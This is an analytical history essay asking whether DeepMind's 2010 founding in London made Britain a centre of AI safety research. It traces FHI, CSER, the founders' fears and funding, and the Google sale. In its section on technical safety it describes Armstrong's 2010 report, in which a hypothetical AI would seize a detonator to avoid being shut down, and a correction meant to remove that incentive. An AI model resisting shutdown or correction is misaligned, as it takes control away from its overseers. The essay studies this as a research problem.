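# DeepMind's London founding as a cause of British AI safety research

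## What was British AI safety research before DeepMind?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory, in London in November 2010. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and Legg already thought that such a machine might destroy humanity. Google bought the company in 2014. Britain has since become the second centre of research on the dangers of advanced AI, after the San Francisco Bay Area. DeepMind's founding in London may explain this, but the sequence of events alone doesn't show that it does.

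The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford, in 2005, five years before DeepMind was founded. FHI became one of the earliest academic centres for AI safety research, which is an obvious objection to the claim that DeepMind started the field in Britain. But rather little of FHI's work in 2010 was about AI, so the objection is weaker than it looks.

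### What the research consists of

AI safety research aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It has philosophical, governance and technical branches, and Sandberg's insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), describes how FHI eventually worked in all three. In philosophy, Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis in 2012, which holds that a machine can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, so intelligence alone does not guarantee good behaviour. Governance researchers study what companies and states do with the technology. For instance, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI projects and found that competitors have reason to choose speed over caution when the winner takes everything.

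In technical safety, researchers design, train and test AI systems so that they do what people intend. An early British example is a five-page mathematical report by Armstrong (2010), *Utility indifference*. Armstrong imagines an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, and a guard with a finger on a detonator. The detonator alone gives little protection, because a capable AI that meant to misbehave would first plan to take control of it. Armstrong proposes changing the AI's preferences so that it no longer cares whether the explosives go off.

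Let u be the AI's utility function, the rule that scores each possible world by how much the AI wants it. Let X be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that triggers the explosives. Among the worlds that share one history up to X, let U₁ be the probability-weighted average score of those where the trigger occurs, and U₀ the same average for those where it does not. Armstrong defines a new utility function v, which equals u where the trigger does not occur and u − U₁ + U₀ where it does. If the triggered worlds averaged 2 points and the others 10, every triggered world gains 8 points, and both groups average 10. An AI that maximises v gains nothing by altering the odds of X, so it has no reason to spend effort on the detonator.

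The proof is sound given its assumptions, but they are large. It assumes that people can read and edit the AI's utility function. People probably couldn't sort possible worlds into the required groups themselves, and Armstrong thought it potentially dangerous to let the AI do it. A machine that rewrote its own code might also find ways round the correction. The report contains only theory about a kind of machine that did not exist, with no tests on a working system, which was typical of technical safety research in 2010.

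### Oxford at the end of 2010

FHI owed its start to one donor, the futurist James Martin. He gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to Tom Ough's account in *The Misfit Prodigy*. Anders Sandberg puts FHI's share at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and says that in its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, Bostrom. For half of the period from 2008 to 2010, Bostrom and Sandberg were the only research staff, according to an FHI report that Sotala quotes in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011).

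Sotala was comparing FHI with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), an American non-profit that worked on AI risk, to decide which deserved donations. The tally gives a good idea of how the Oxford staff spent their time. FHI organised three events in those two years, none of them about AI: a workshop on cognitive enhancement (improving human thinking with drugs or other technology), a symposium on the same subject, and a meeting about governance in turbulent times. The 22 journal articles that the institute highlighted had 59 citations in all on Google Scholar, some of them by the institute's own authors, and 39 of the 59 were to a single article on cognitive enhancement. An advertisement that Moral Machines reprinted in *PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009) sought a fellow in "interdisciplinary science or philosophy", rather than a machine-learning engineer,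 for two years on a salary of at most £38,757.

Money explains much of this. FHI's first large project was a study of human enhancement, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. Sandberg recalls that researchers took on less relevant subjects to pay the bills, and that outside faculty members on the appointment panels narrowed the choice of staff. Members had discussed their worries about AI for years, and the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on AI risk, spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes, where AI was one topic among several. But Sandberg says that AI was not yet a core part of the institute's academic work. His account deserves some trust on this point, since a loyal insider writing in 2024 had good reason to exaggerate the institute's early interest in AI.

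Policy work was similarly general. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) helped to run a day-long meeting of academics and policymakers, under Sir Crispin Tickell, on what governments, particularly Britain's, could do to make society more resilient to catastrophes. The institute's *Record of the workshop on policy foresight and global catastrophic risks* (2008) is at most a precursor to AI governance research.

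The turn towards AI began in 2009, when Bostrom started writing a book about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. FHI circulated an early manuscript in January 2011 at its first conference explicitly about AI, where Hassabis gave a talk two months after founding DeepMind. The institute then hired Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. At the end of 2010, Britain therefore had at least one technical report and an institute whose director was writing a book about superintelligence, but no established technical team.

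Oxford was also where effective altruism began to form, as a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Its first organisation in the city was Giving What We Can, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and the trainee doctor Bernadette Young launched in November 2009 with 23 members. Members pledged a large part of their income to cost-effective charities. According to the group's own history, 64 people had joined within a year, with pledges worth $21 million, and volunteers ran it until the summer of 2012. Ord's best-known early paper compared health programmes in poor countries. The group did not do AI safety research, but it shared people and ideas with FHI. Ord also wrote papers with Bostrom and Sandberg, and the movement took up FHI's concern with existential risk. The connection later brought money too. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, an American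 foundation close to the movement, granted FHI £13.3 million, roughly ten times what Martin had given in the first six years.

### Cambridge and Jaan Tallinn

The next British organisation, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), began at Cambridge in 2012, after DeepMind's founding. One of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind and an adviser to it. If DeepMind's presence in London produced new safety organisations, CSER is the first one to examine.

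In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, the philosopher Huw Price (2013) recalls sharing a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI-related accident as high as that of dying from heart disease or cancer. Price had heard the argument about AI before, but had never met anyone who found it so pressing. He was about to take up a new professorship at Cambridge and already knew Martin Rees, the cosmologist and master of Trinity College, who had long warned about dangerous technology, especially biotechnology. Price introduced Tallinn to Rees, and the three founded the centre together. Tallinn therefore played a large part in its founding, and Price names AI as the subject "that got me into this business".

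Tallinn's fear probably did not come from DeepMind. In February 2011, a representative of the Singularity Institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas, had found none, and was now a donor. The representative was trying to impress GiveWell and may have exaggerated the story of the failed search. Still, the account places Tallinn's commitment within three months of DeepMind's founding and traces it to American arguments. On this evidence, it seems more likely that one preoccupation led to both Tallinn's interest in DeepMind and role in CSER than that the first led to the second.

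DeepMind may still have had some influence. Investors hear about progress before the public does, and what Tallinn heard from DeepMind may have sharpened the worry he voiced in the taxi. Neither Price's essay nor CSER's anniversary account (2021) mentions DeepMind, though both are short and neither set out to list every influence. Oxford's influence is easier to document. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became CSER's founding executive director and, according to Sandberg, was instrumental in setting it up. Price's new job and Rees's position at Cambridge are enough to explain why the centre is there.

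### What kind of cause?

"Because" in the original claim could refer to a necessary condition or a contributing cause. Without a necessary condition, the result would not have happened. A contributing cause made the result larger, earlier or more likely, but some form of it would have happened anyway. Martin's money was plausibly a necessary condition of FHI's opening in 2005, since ordinary academic funders avoided such topics. Ó hÉigeartaigh's work looks more like a contributing cause of CSER, which already had three determined founders.

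Either reading depends on what would have happened if DeepMind had been based elsewhere. A DeepMind in California would still have built its systems, and philosophers in Oxford would still have read about them. So even good evidence that the company's work alarmed British researchers would not show that its being in London mattered.

DeepMind did not cause FHI, Giving What We Can or Bostrom's decision to write about AI, because all of them came first. Dates are much less useful for judging its influence on what came afterwards. FHI turned to AI in 2011, weeks after DeepMind's founding, but Bostrom's manuscript would have led it there anyway. FHI's age also doesn't show that a field would have developed without DeepMind. A handful of people were at work in 2010, but without the company they might have stayed a handful or run out of money.

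DeepMind may well have made people listen to early British warnings about catastrophic risk from AI, but it did not prompt all of them. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a chapter on the history of British AI regulation, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write that impressive developments from companies like DeepMind began to spark British concern about such risk from around 2012. But DeepMind published its first well-known results, on Atari games, in 2013, and the 2012 breakthrough that the chapter describes came from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto. The British warnings it cites are Stephen Hawking's and Bostrom's, both from 2014, and Bostrom had been preparing his since 2009.

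A better test is to ask how DeepMind could have helped. Tallinn told a CSER panel that in 2011 the study of existential risk lacked funding, talent and reputation. A successful AI company nearby might have eased any of these shortages. DeepMind apparently did not help with FHI's funding, since Sandberg attributes 60 per cent of the institute's money from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20 per cent to the reinsurer Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. That leaves talent and reputation, which are harder to trace through accounts.

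"Britain's position" also needs a measurable definition. Here it means the number of researchers working on AI safety in Britain, the number of organisations employing them, the number of papers they publish, and the amount funders spend on the work there. Spending counts as British if the work is done in Britain, even if the funder is foreign, so Open Philanthropy's grant to Oxford counts. All four figures were tiny at the end of 2010. One of Sotala's readers estimated FHI's whole budget for the year to September 2009 at about £462,000 by doubling the donations in its annual report, and most of the work that budget paid for had nothing to do with AI.

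Britain ranked high in the field even though its research effort was small. The same £462,000 was worth about $711,000, while the Singularity Institute took in $628,000 in 2009 and paid salaries to three people. The American institute focused far more on AI, but the two organisations were about equally small. There were so few institutes in the world that one Oxford philosopher with a patron was enough to put Britain near the top. The case that DeepMind gave Britain its high rank is therefore weaker than the case that it helped turn a few paid posts into a profession.

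## Why was DeepMind in London, and how nearly did it go elsewhere?

DeepMind began in London mostly because its founders already lived there. Hassabis and Suleyman grew up in the city, and Legg had come from abroad to work at one of its universities. Keeping the company there took more effort, because its first large investor and two of the firms that tried to buy it reportedly wanted it in California.

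DeepMind's reasons for staying in London affect how much credit it deserves for the British AI safety research that followed. If British universities brought its founders together and supplied its staff, DeepMind was partly a product of British strengths that might have produced a good deal of this research without it.

### How the founders met

The fullest account of the early years is Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article based on 25 mostly anonymous sources. Hassabis and Suleyman were friends while Hassabis was still at school. Hassabis later studied computer science at Cambridge and ran a video-game studio until 2005. He then started a PhD in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), because he thought he needed to understand the brain before he could build AGI. Legg, a New Zealander, came to UCL's Gatsby Unit, which studies the mathematics of learning in brains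 and machines, and met Hassabis at the university. DeepMind's first office was in an attic on Russell Square, across the road from UCL.

In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby told the podcaster Ferriss that a lecture Legg gave in 2009 "caused the foundation of DeepMind". Legg predicted in the lecture that superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Mallaby probably overstates the lecture's role. Charles Matthews, who taught Hassabis the board game Go at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis was already planning a career in AI at the age of 20. Without Legg, Hassabis would probably still have started an AI company at some point, most likely in London, though perhaps not one that aimed openly at AGI in 2010.

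Hassabis came to UCL for the neuroscience and Legg for the theory of learning. UCL was strong in both, so their meeting there was more than coincidence, though other universities were strong in both too.

### The reasons they gave

The founders' stated reasons for choosing London are recollections. Hassabis gave the most detailed ones sixteen years later, in April 2026, when the investor Harry Stebbings asked him on a podcast why he had never moved to the United States. According to the transcript on Versolexis, Hassabis answered that Britain had three or four of the world's ten best universities, and that nobody had yet gathered their graduates into an ambitious technology company. He said DeepMind faced less competition for such people than it would have in California, and could also recruit from the best universities in the rest of Europe. He added that being far from Silicon Valley meant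 missing the gossip but made it easier to think deeply. The transcript was generated automatically, but The American Bazaar reported the same remarks about talent that month.

Hassabis gave a similar answer at a London event described in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026). He wanted to show that Britain could build such a company, but his main reason was that American firms were overlooking the talent there. He said he knew that DeepMind would have "the field to ourselves" for four or five years. That figure is probably hindsight, since nobody in 2010 could have known when the large companies would start competing. The claim about talent is easier to believe, because Hodson also found that many early recruits came from Europe, where Google and Facebook were paying less attention.

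Suleyman gave an earlier explanation. Business Insider's *DeepMind cofounder* reported that he told a technology conference in December 2016 that being in London, "somewhat removed" from Silicon Valley's way of doing things, had helped the company succeed. He was describing a benefit of the location, which may not be why the founders chose it. He also said that the very best people can work anywhere in the world. If so, British graduates had more options than Hassabis suggests, although the two men may be describing different years, since many more companies were competing for AI researchers by 2016.

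Safety is not among these reasons. The podcast is fairly good evidence of this, because Hassabis discussed AI safety at length earlier in the conversation but did not mention it when he explained the choice of London. He came closest at the London event, where he said that the makers of AI "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S." and that the world needed a global perspective on the technology, including its ethics. Ahmed (2026), in *Forget the chatbot wars*, took this to be a worry that AI would reflect a single way of thinking. A worry about whose values shape the technology overlaps with safety, but Hassabis was describing a benefit of London in 2026, and he named talent as the main reason for starting there.

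Hassabis did connect safety with location in another way. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography quotes a passage in which Hassabis imagines elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on the safe creation of superintelligence. Mallaby compares the idea to the secret camp in New Mexico used by the wartime atomic bomb project. This idea is unlikely to explain why DeepMind chose an attic in central London.

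### Thiel's money

DeepMind first came under pressure to leave London when it raised its first serious money. In August 2010, three months before the company's official founding, Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a futurist conference in San Francisco. Hodson writes that the talk was a pretext for getting a minute with the investor Peter Thiel, who funded the event. At a party in Thiel's house, Hassabis talked to him about the tension between the bishop and the knight in chess, a conversation opener he had prepared for a year, and Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day. Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

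Thiel wanted the company in Silicon Valley, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, which reported a talk Hassabis gave in London in 2017. Hassabis recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and thought nobody could build a big technology company outside the Valley. "Eventually we convinced him that there were good reasons to be in London," he said. A viewer's notes on the documentary *The Thinking Game* describe the same disagreement and add that Hassabis wanted to avoid a culture in which people churn through start-ups every year. The film's account probably also came from Hassabis, so it adds little independent support.

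If Thiel had made moving to California a condition of investing, Hassabis would have found it hard to refuse. Thiel provided 70 per cent of the money, and a passage from Mallaby's book that Ferriss read out mentions only one other person who had come near to investing seriously, an eccentric financier called David Gammon. But Hassabis said, in remarks reprinted in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), that Thiel decided to invest within the first meeting. Since he decided that quickly, he probably didn't make relocation a condition. Thiel seems to have strongly preferred California but given it up without much resistance.

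Thiel could not have forced a move after he invested. The founders always held a majority on the board, according to a DeepMind spokesperson cited in an article carried by Pulse. By the article's figures, the founders together held 31 per cent of the shares when DeepMind was sold to Google, and Thiel's fund held 27 per cent. The article says the fund owned more than all three founders, but this is true only of each founder individually.

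Jaan Tallinn, the other known safety-minded investor, had far less power. He said in a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with a stake of about 1 per cent. His missing the first round also makes it a little more likely that he feared AI before he invested in DeepMind.

### Three offers

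By late 2012 Thiel would not invest more because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Another *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography, on the Substack Millicosm, reports that London's venture capitalists could not replace his money and that Hassabis was spending half his time fundraising in California. He hated it and decided to sell the company.

Hodson, by contrast, writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games, so Hassabis didn't need to sell. This matters because a desperate seller would have had to move DeepMind if the buyer insisted. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours, while Hassabis refused to speak to Hodson, but Hassabis isn't a neutral source on his own motives. Both accounts could be true if DeepMind could pay its bills but couldn't afford the computers and salaries its ambitions required. In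 Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said he accepted a low price mostly because Google had enormous computing power.

Elon Musk, who already owned about 3 per cent of DeepMind, tried to buy the rest, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity. The LessWrong *Book review* notes that Mallaby says little about why the founders refused. The reviewer thinks they refused because Google promised them computing power, and doubts that Musk could have raised enough money without Thiel. None of these reasons concerns location, and DeepMind might have moved to California or stayed in London under Musk, so the rejected bid is not evidence that London nearly lost the company.

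Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who did not seem to him to understand that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Pulse cites a report by the technology publication The Information that both Facebook and Google wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, so Facebook's wish for a move cannot by itself explain why it lost.

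Google completed the purchase in January 2014, and DeepMind stayed in London. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* reported at the time that the company "will remain based in London" and would answer to Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer in the United States. It is less clear whether Google was bound to keep it there. Hodson writes that Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating and "always insisted" on London, and describes a written agreement on ethics and safety, but does not list the location among the agreed terms. City AM's sentence could describe a contractual promise or just a plan. The evidence supports the claim that Hassabis demanded London and Google went along with it, but not that London was a condition of the sale.

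Google had practical reasons to agree to keep DeepMind in London. It was paying for a staff of fewer than 100 people, many of them recruited in Europe, and some would presumably have resigned if told to move to California. Facebook was also a credible alternative for the founders. Google had already acquired the London site for its new headquarters at King's Cross in 2013, the year before the purchase, according to *The new Square Mile*, a newsletter on British technology. Leaving DeepMind in London therefore caused Google little difficulty, at least at first. The arrangement lasted twelve years, until daily control passed to an executive in California in August 2026. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) nevertheless quotes Google as still committed to its London presence.

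### Chance or British universities?

DeepMind ended up in London partly by luck. Hassabis was a Londoner with a school friend who wanted to change the world, and Legg arrived at UCL while Hassabis was there. Thiel could also have pushed harder for a move. Much also depended on Hassabis's own stubbornness, which was neither luck nor a national strength. *The new Square Mile* cites a Financial Times article by Tim Bradshaw, who wrote that many people credit Hassabis's resistance to moving for London's thriving AI industry. Bradshaw was reporting opinion about AI companies in general, but his account fits the record of the negotiations.

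The universities also contributed a good deal by educating Hassabis, bringing Legg to Britain and training some of the first recruits. The founders plausibly would not have met without UCL, while the wider supply of graduates seems more to have helped the company grow. But good universities can't be the whole explanation, because Oxford, Cambridge and London had been producing excellent scientists for a very long time and, by Hassabis's own account, nobody had built a company like this with them.

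Britain was also short of the capital that DeepMind most needed. Hassabis told Stebbings that when he was raising money for DeepMind, Britain lacked investors willing to fund a company's later growth, and that it still does. An American provided most of the first round, and an American company later bought DeepMind. Many of DeepMind's people came from British universities, but its capital came from California, so British strengths only partly explain the company. Without DeepMind, the same graduates would still have existed, but Suleyman listed the alternatives for such people as finance, New York and Silicon Valley.

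The most likely alternative is therefore that DeepMind started in London and then left. How much Britain lost would have depended heavily on when. If Thiel had insisted on a move in 2010, Britain would have lost three founders and an idea. A move at Google's insistence in 2014 would have taken away most of a working laboratory, though staff who refused to go could have joined British universities or started their own companies.

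## What did the founders fear from advanced AI?

Legg was writing about the dangers of AI before he met Hassabis, though safety played no visible part in the choice of London. Legg feared that a machine more intelligent than people might wipe them out. Hassabis shared some of this fear and hoped that a single careful project could prevent the worst. Suleyman worried more about who would control the technology and who would lose out because of it. Legg's views are well documented because he wrote them down at the time, but the evidence for the other two founders' views is thinner and mostly dates from later.

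### Legg's thesis

In *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis at the University of Lugano in Switzerland, Legg (2008) studied AIXI, his supervisor Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. This would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build AIXI, but mathematicians can prove things about it.

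Legg used the same ideas to define intelligence. An agent's score is the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V. Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The formula measures how well an agent achieves goals in general, but not whether those goals are good for anyone, so a machine could score very highly and still be dangerous.

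Legg thought such machines might be possible fairly soon. The human cortex has about 10^14 connections between neurons, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second, which gives a crude estimate of 10^16 operations a second for the brain. The fastest supercomputer of the day performed 10^15. Legg reckoned that even if the estimate was a hundred times too low, a fast enough computer would exist within about ten years. He admitted that nobody knew whether the right programs would exist by then.

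Legg discusses the danger in less than three pages at the end of his thesis. He begins with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. People dominate the Earth through intelligence rather than size or strength, so the consequences of losing that lead are hard to imagine. Legg writes that intelligent machines could bring great wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario", but he doesn't predict disaster. He adds that a superintelligent machine would have something close to absolute power, which could serve good or bad intentions.

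He concludes that people should prepare early, even if the chance of such a machine is small. Societies argued for centuries about racial and gender equality, so they are unlikely to settle harder questions in the few years after AGI starts to look likely. This argument is sensible, and it doesn't depend on a predicted date for AGI or an estimate of the risk.

The thesis also indicates where Legg looked for allies. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation working on safe AI, and mentioned Bostrom and Rees only in a list of notable people who had discussed the danger. He hoped AIXI theory could help, and noted that Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, was examining whether the theory could be used to study safety. Legg therefore brought his worry to London from abroad, and would probably have taken it to any other city.

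### The Halloween lecture

On 31 October 2009, while at UCL, Legg gave a public talk at Birkbeck College in London for the UK Transhumanist Association, a group interested in using technology to improve human beings. The Lecture List's advertisement for the talk, *Machine super intelligence*, gives the last topic as whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) reports that 50 people came and describes Legg's last slide, called the Halloween Scenario.

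On the slide, Legg assumed that desktop computers would run at a petaflop, or 10^15 operations a second, by the early 2020s. Researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be trying to build AGI modelled on the brain. The most promising would get time on the largest supercomputers, which would run at an exaflop, a thousand times faster than the desktops. An exaflop is a hundred times Legg's estimate for the brain, so it covers the margin of error he had allowed in the thesis.

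Wood described the danger that a program almost as capable as a person when run on a desktop computer might suddenly become superintelligent on a supercomputer, with unpredictable results. Meanwhile, according to the slide, there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI", the usual name for AI that stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes. Legg expected safety research to lose a race against AI research. The weakest step in the argument is the jump to superintelligence, since a thousand times more computing power need not bring a comparable gain in ability. Legg said in 2011 that returns from extra computing power might diminish sharply.

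Wood considered two responses and liked neither. He thought it would be very hard to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, because people were working on AGI independently in many countries. Trusting that AGI would take longer seemed reckless to him. He ended by asking anyone who could give a good talk on Friendly AI to get in touch, so London in 2009 apparently had an audience for the subject but no obvious speaker.

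This may be the lecture that, according to Mallaby, led to DeepMind's founding. The match is uncertain because Mallaby says Legg predicted superintelligence for 2030, while the slide described the early 2020s, and Wood doesn't mention Hassabis. Either way, Hassabis founded DeepMind with Legg a year after Legg had said publicly that AGI might arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe.

### The numbers Legg gave in 2011

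In June 2011, seven months after DeepMind's founding, Legg answered emailed questions for a series of interviews with experts on AI risk. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, assuming no catastrophe halted progress.

These dates are less exact than they look. In December 2011 Legg wrote that he was leaving his forecast unchanged, but described it as a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. If the curve starts at the time of writing, these figures imply a 90 per cent chance by about 2036, rather than 2050. He has been much more consistent about the date for which he gives even odds. Frontier Voices' profile *Shane Legg* reports that he first gave even odds for 2028 in 2009 and said much the same in December 2025, though for a "minimal AGI" that no longer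 fails at mental tasks in ways that would surprise us in a person.

Legg gave his best-known answer when the interviewer asked how likely human extinction was "as a result of badly done AI". He said it depended on definitions, since he thought humanity would probably die out eventually and technology would likely play a part. On extinction within something like a year of human-level AI, he said, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

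The question assumed that somebody had already built AI badly, so on a literal reading the overall chance that AI kills everyone is lower than Legg's 5 to 50 per cent. If half of all attempts to build AI went badly and the rest were harmless, the range would be 2.5 to 25 per cent. Legg may have ignored the condition, and so wide a range mostly reflects his uncertainty. But even the low end helps to explain why he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He put an engineered pathogen a close second, though he admitted knowing little about pathogens.

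Shane Legg thought the human team behind the first human-level machine was more likely to scale it up than the machine itself was, at least at first. He considered prolonged human suffering quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it "pretty efficiently".

### Why study safety inside an AGI company?

The interviewer also asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg called this a "chicken and egg issue". He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone on how a human-level AI would work, and asked how anyone could make something safe without properly understanding it. He said some theoretical questions were worth studying, but an abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

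This is more sceptical than Legg's thesis, where he had hoped that AIXI, a very abstract theory, would help with safety. Armstrong's report on utility indifference partly supports the later view. Armstrong's method needs a utility function that people can read and edit, and the neural networks DeepMind went on to build do not contain one in any readable form. But the problem Armstrong was trying to solve, that a capable AI may have reason to disable its own off switch, doesn't depend on the AI's internal design. Legg seems to have been right that abstract work would struggle to produce solutions, though researchers could still use it to find problems early.

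Legg did not mention DeepMind in these answers, but they give a reason to do safety research inside a company that builds AGI. If safety depends on knowing how AGI works, and people learn this mainly by building it, then the builders will be the first to know enough. Unlike philosophers at Oxford, they will also have the systems to experiment on and the power to change a design when they find a fault.

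The argument also depends on there being enough time between when researchers understand AGI and when it becomes dangerous. The Halloween Scenario suggests that there might be very little. Dirk Bruere, a reader of Wood's article, had raised this problem in a 2009 comment, saying that people could probably create Friendly AI only once they understood AGI, and so "possibly too late".

Under the 2011 interview, another reader objected that trying to understand AGI is different from trying to build it. The reader proposed that researchers study a family of possible designs, verify that it was safe, and only then explore within it. The distinction between understanding and building is sound, and Legg's thesis is a study of a machine that nobody can build. But researchers would have to verify the family without trying any of its designs, and nobody knew how to do that in 2011.

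It would be more practical to experiment on weak systems, which can do little harm and may teach researchers something about stronger ones. Universities can do this too, if they can afford the computers. Legg's argument is therefore a good reason to do safety research close to working AI systems, but a weaker reason to do it in a company whose purpose is to reach AGI.

Building AGI to learn how to make it safe also brings the danger closer. Legg's own answers support this objection. Asked which milestone would put human-level AI within five years, he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and apply what it learned in one to others. DeepMind's Atari program, which learned to play from screen images, did not fully meet this test, but the company was clearly working towards it. Legg also feared that large companies or governments might secretly panic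 about AI and start an arms race, and a successful AGI company could easily set off such a panic.

People usually defend building AGI by arguing that somebody will build it anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. Legg's slide assumed that many groups would be trying by the early 2020s, but Hassabis, at least in hindsight, expected years without serious competition. The founders can't easily rely on both expectations. If few others were trying, DeepMind probably sped up progress more than it would have in a crowded field.

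Legg's answer about money contains a better defence. He said that work on AI risk needed much more funding, but that the biggest obstacle was cultural. Serious study of the risks would "remain fringe", he said, until people believed that human-level AI might come in their lifetimes. He expected progress in AI to change their minds. On this view, DeepMind could help safety research just by succeeding, because its results would make the old warnings credible, though it could have done this from California as well as from London.

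### One project or a check on power

Hassabis wanted to avoid a dangerous race by having only one team. Mallaby writes that Hassabis never belonged to the Singularity crowd, but shared its assumption that a "singleton", here a single leading project, offered the best chance of safe AI. The secluded research centre he imagined would have no competitors, so by the logic of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, it would have no reason to skimp on caution.

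The idea of a single project could work only if that project got well ahead and the strongest researchers elsewhere agreed to join it or stay out of the way. Instead, Musk, who had failed to buy DeepMind, helped to found a rival, OpenAI, in 2015. Mallaby describes this as the moment when believers in a single project lost their Eden. Within months of OpenAI releasing its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, Hassabis was telling Mallaby, "This is wartime". It is hard to judge how firmly Hassabis held to the idea in DeepMind's early years, because Mallaby says only that it came up in conversation from time to time.

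Suleyman came to AI with an interest in social justice, having helped to set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London. He was wary of leaving such a powerful technology to a corporation, and of the three founders he was the keenest to press Google for an ethics and safety board. He later warned that job losses from AI could ruin governments' tax receipts.

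Legg's and Suleyman's fears call for different remedies. Legg feared a machine that did not do what its makers intended, which could be fatal even if they were decent people, while the harms Suleyman feared could come from a machine that did exactly what its owner wanted. Hassabis's single project might reduce the first danger by removing the pressure to hurry, but it would make the second worse because very few people would control the result. An outside board could in principle watch for both kinds of harm, which may be why founders with such different worries could all support one.

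Only part of Suleyman's concern leads to AI safety research, because most work on jobs and inequality isn't about preventing severe harm from advanced AI. So the case that DeepMind's founders brought a commitment to safety research to London rests mainly on Legg.

### Did the fear produce research before 2014?

There is no public record of a safety team, a safety paper or a safety budget at DeepMind before its sale to Google, and its first known safety hires came later. FHI, a small philosophy institute in Oxford, had hired two technical safety researchers by 2012. For most of DeepMind's time as an independent company, FHI had more people known to be working on technical safety than DeepMind did, even though one of DeepMind's founders had said he was worried about advanced AI. There is also no sign that DeepMind paid for such work elsewhere in Britain.

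The record is incomplete. A small private company had no duty to publish its budget, and Legg may have spent many hours on safety without writing a paper. A slow start would also fit his chicken-and-egg argument, because the company had few systems to study in its first years. A founder would have hired engineers first whether he believed that argument or used it as an excuse, so the gap in the record is poor evidence about Legg's sincerity.

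DeepMind added no known safety research to Britain's small total between 2010 and the end of 2013. This is better evidence of the company's effect on Britain than of what its founders privately thought. Their fear first had a visible result in the negotiations with Google, when they asked for independent oversight of the technology they were selling.

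## What safety conditions came with the Google sale, and did they hold?

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, they reportedly obtained promises that an ethics and safety board would oversee the technology and that armed forces and intelligence agencies would not use it. Neither promise lasted. The board held one known meeting, and in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks.

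Both promises concerned what Google could do with DeepMind's technology. British safety research depended more on funding and the freedom to choose what to study, and no known term of the sale guaranteed either.

### What Google agreed to

Neither company has published the terms. Outsiders know about them only from the founders' later remarks and from journalists with unnamed sources.

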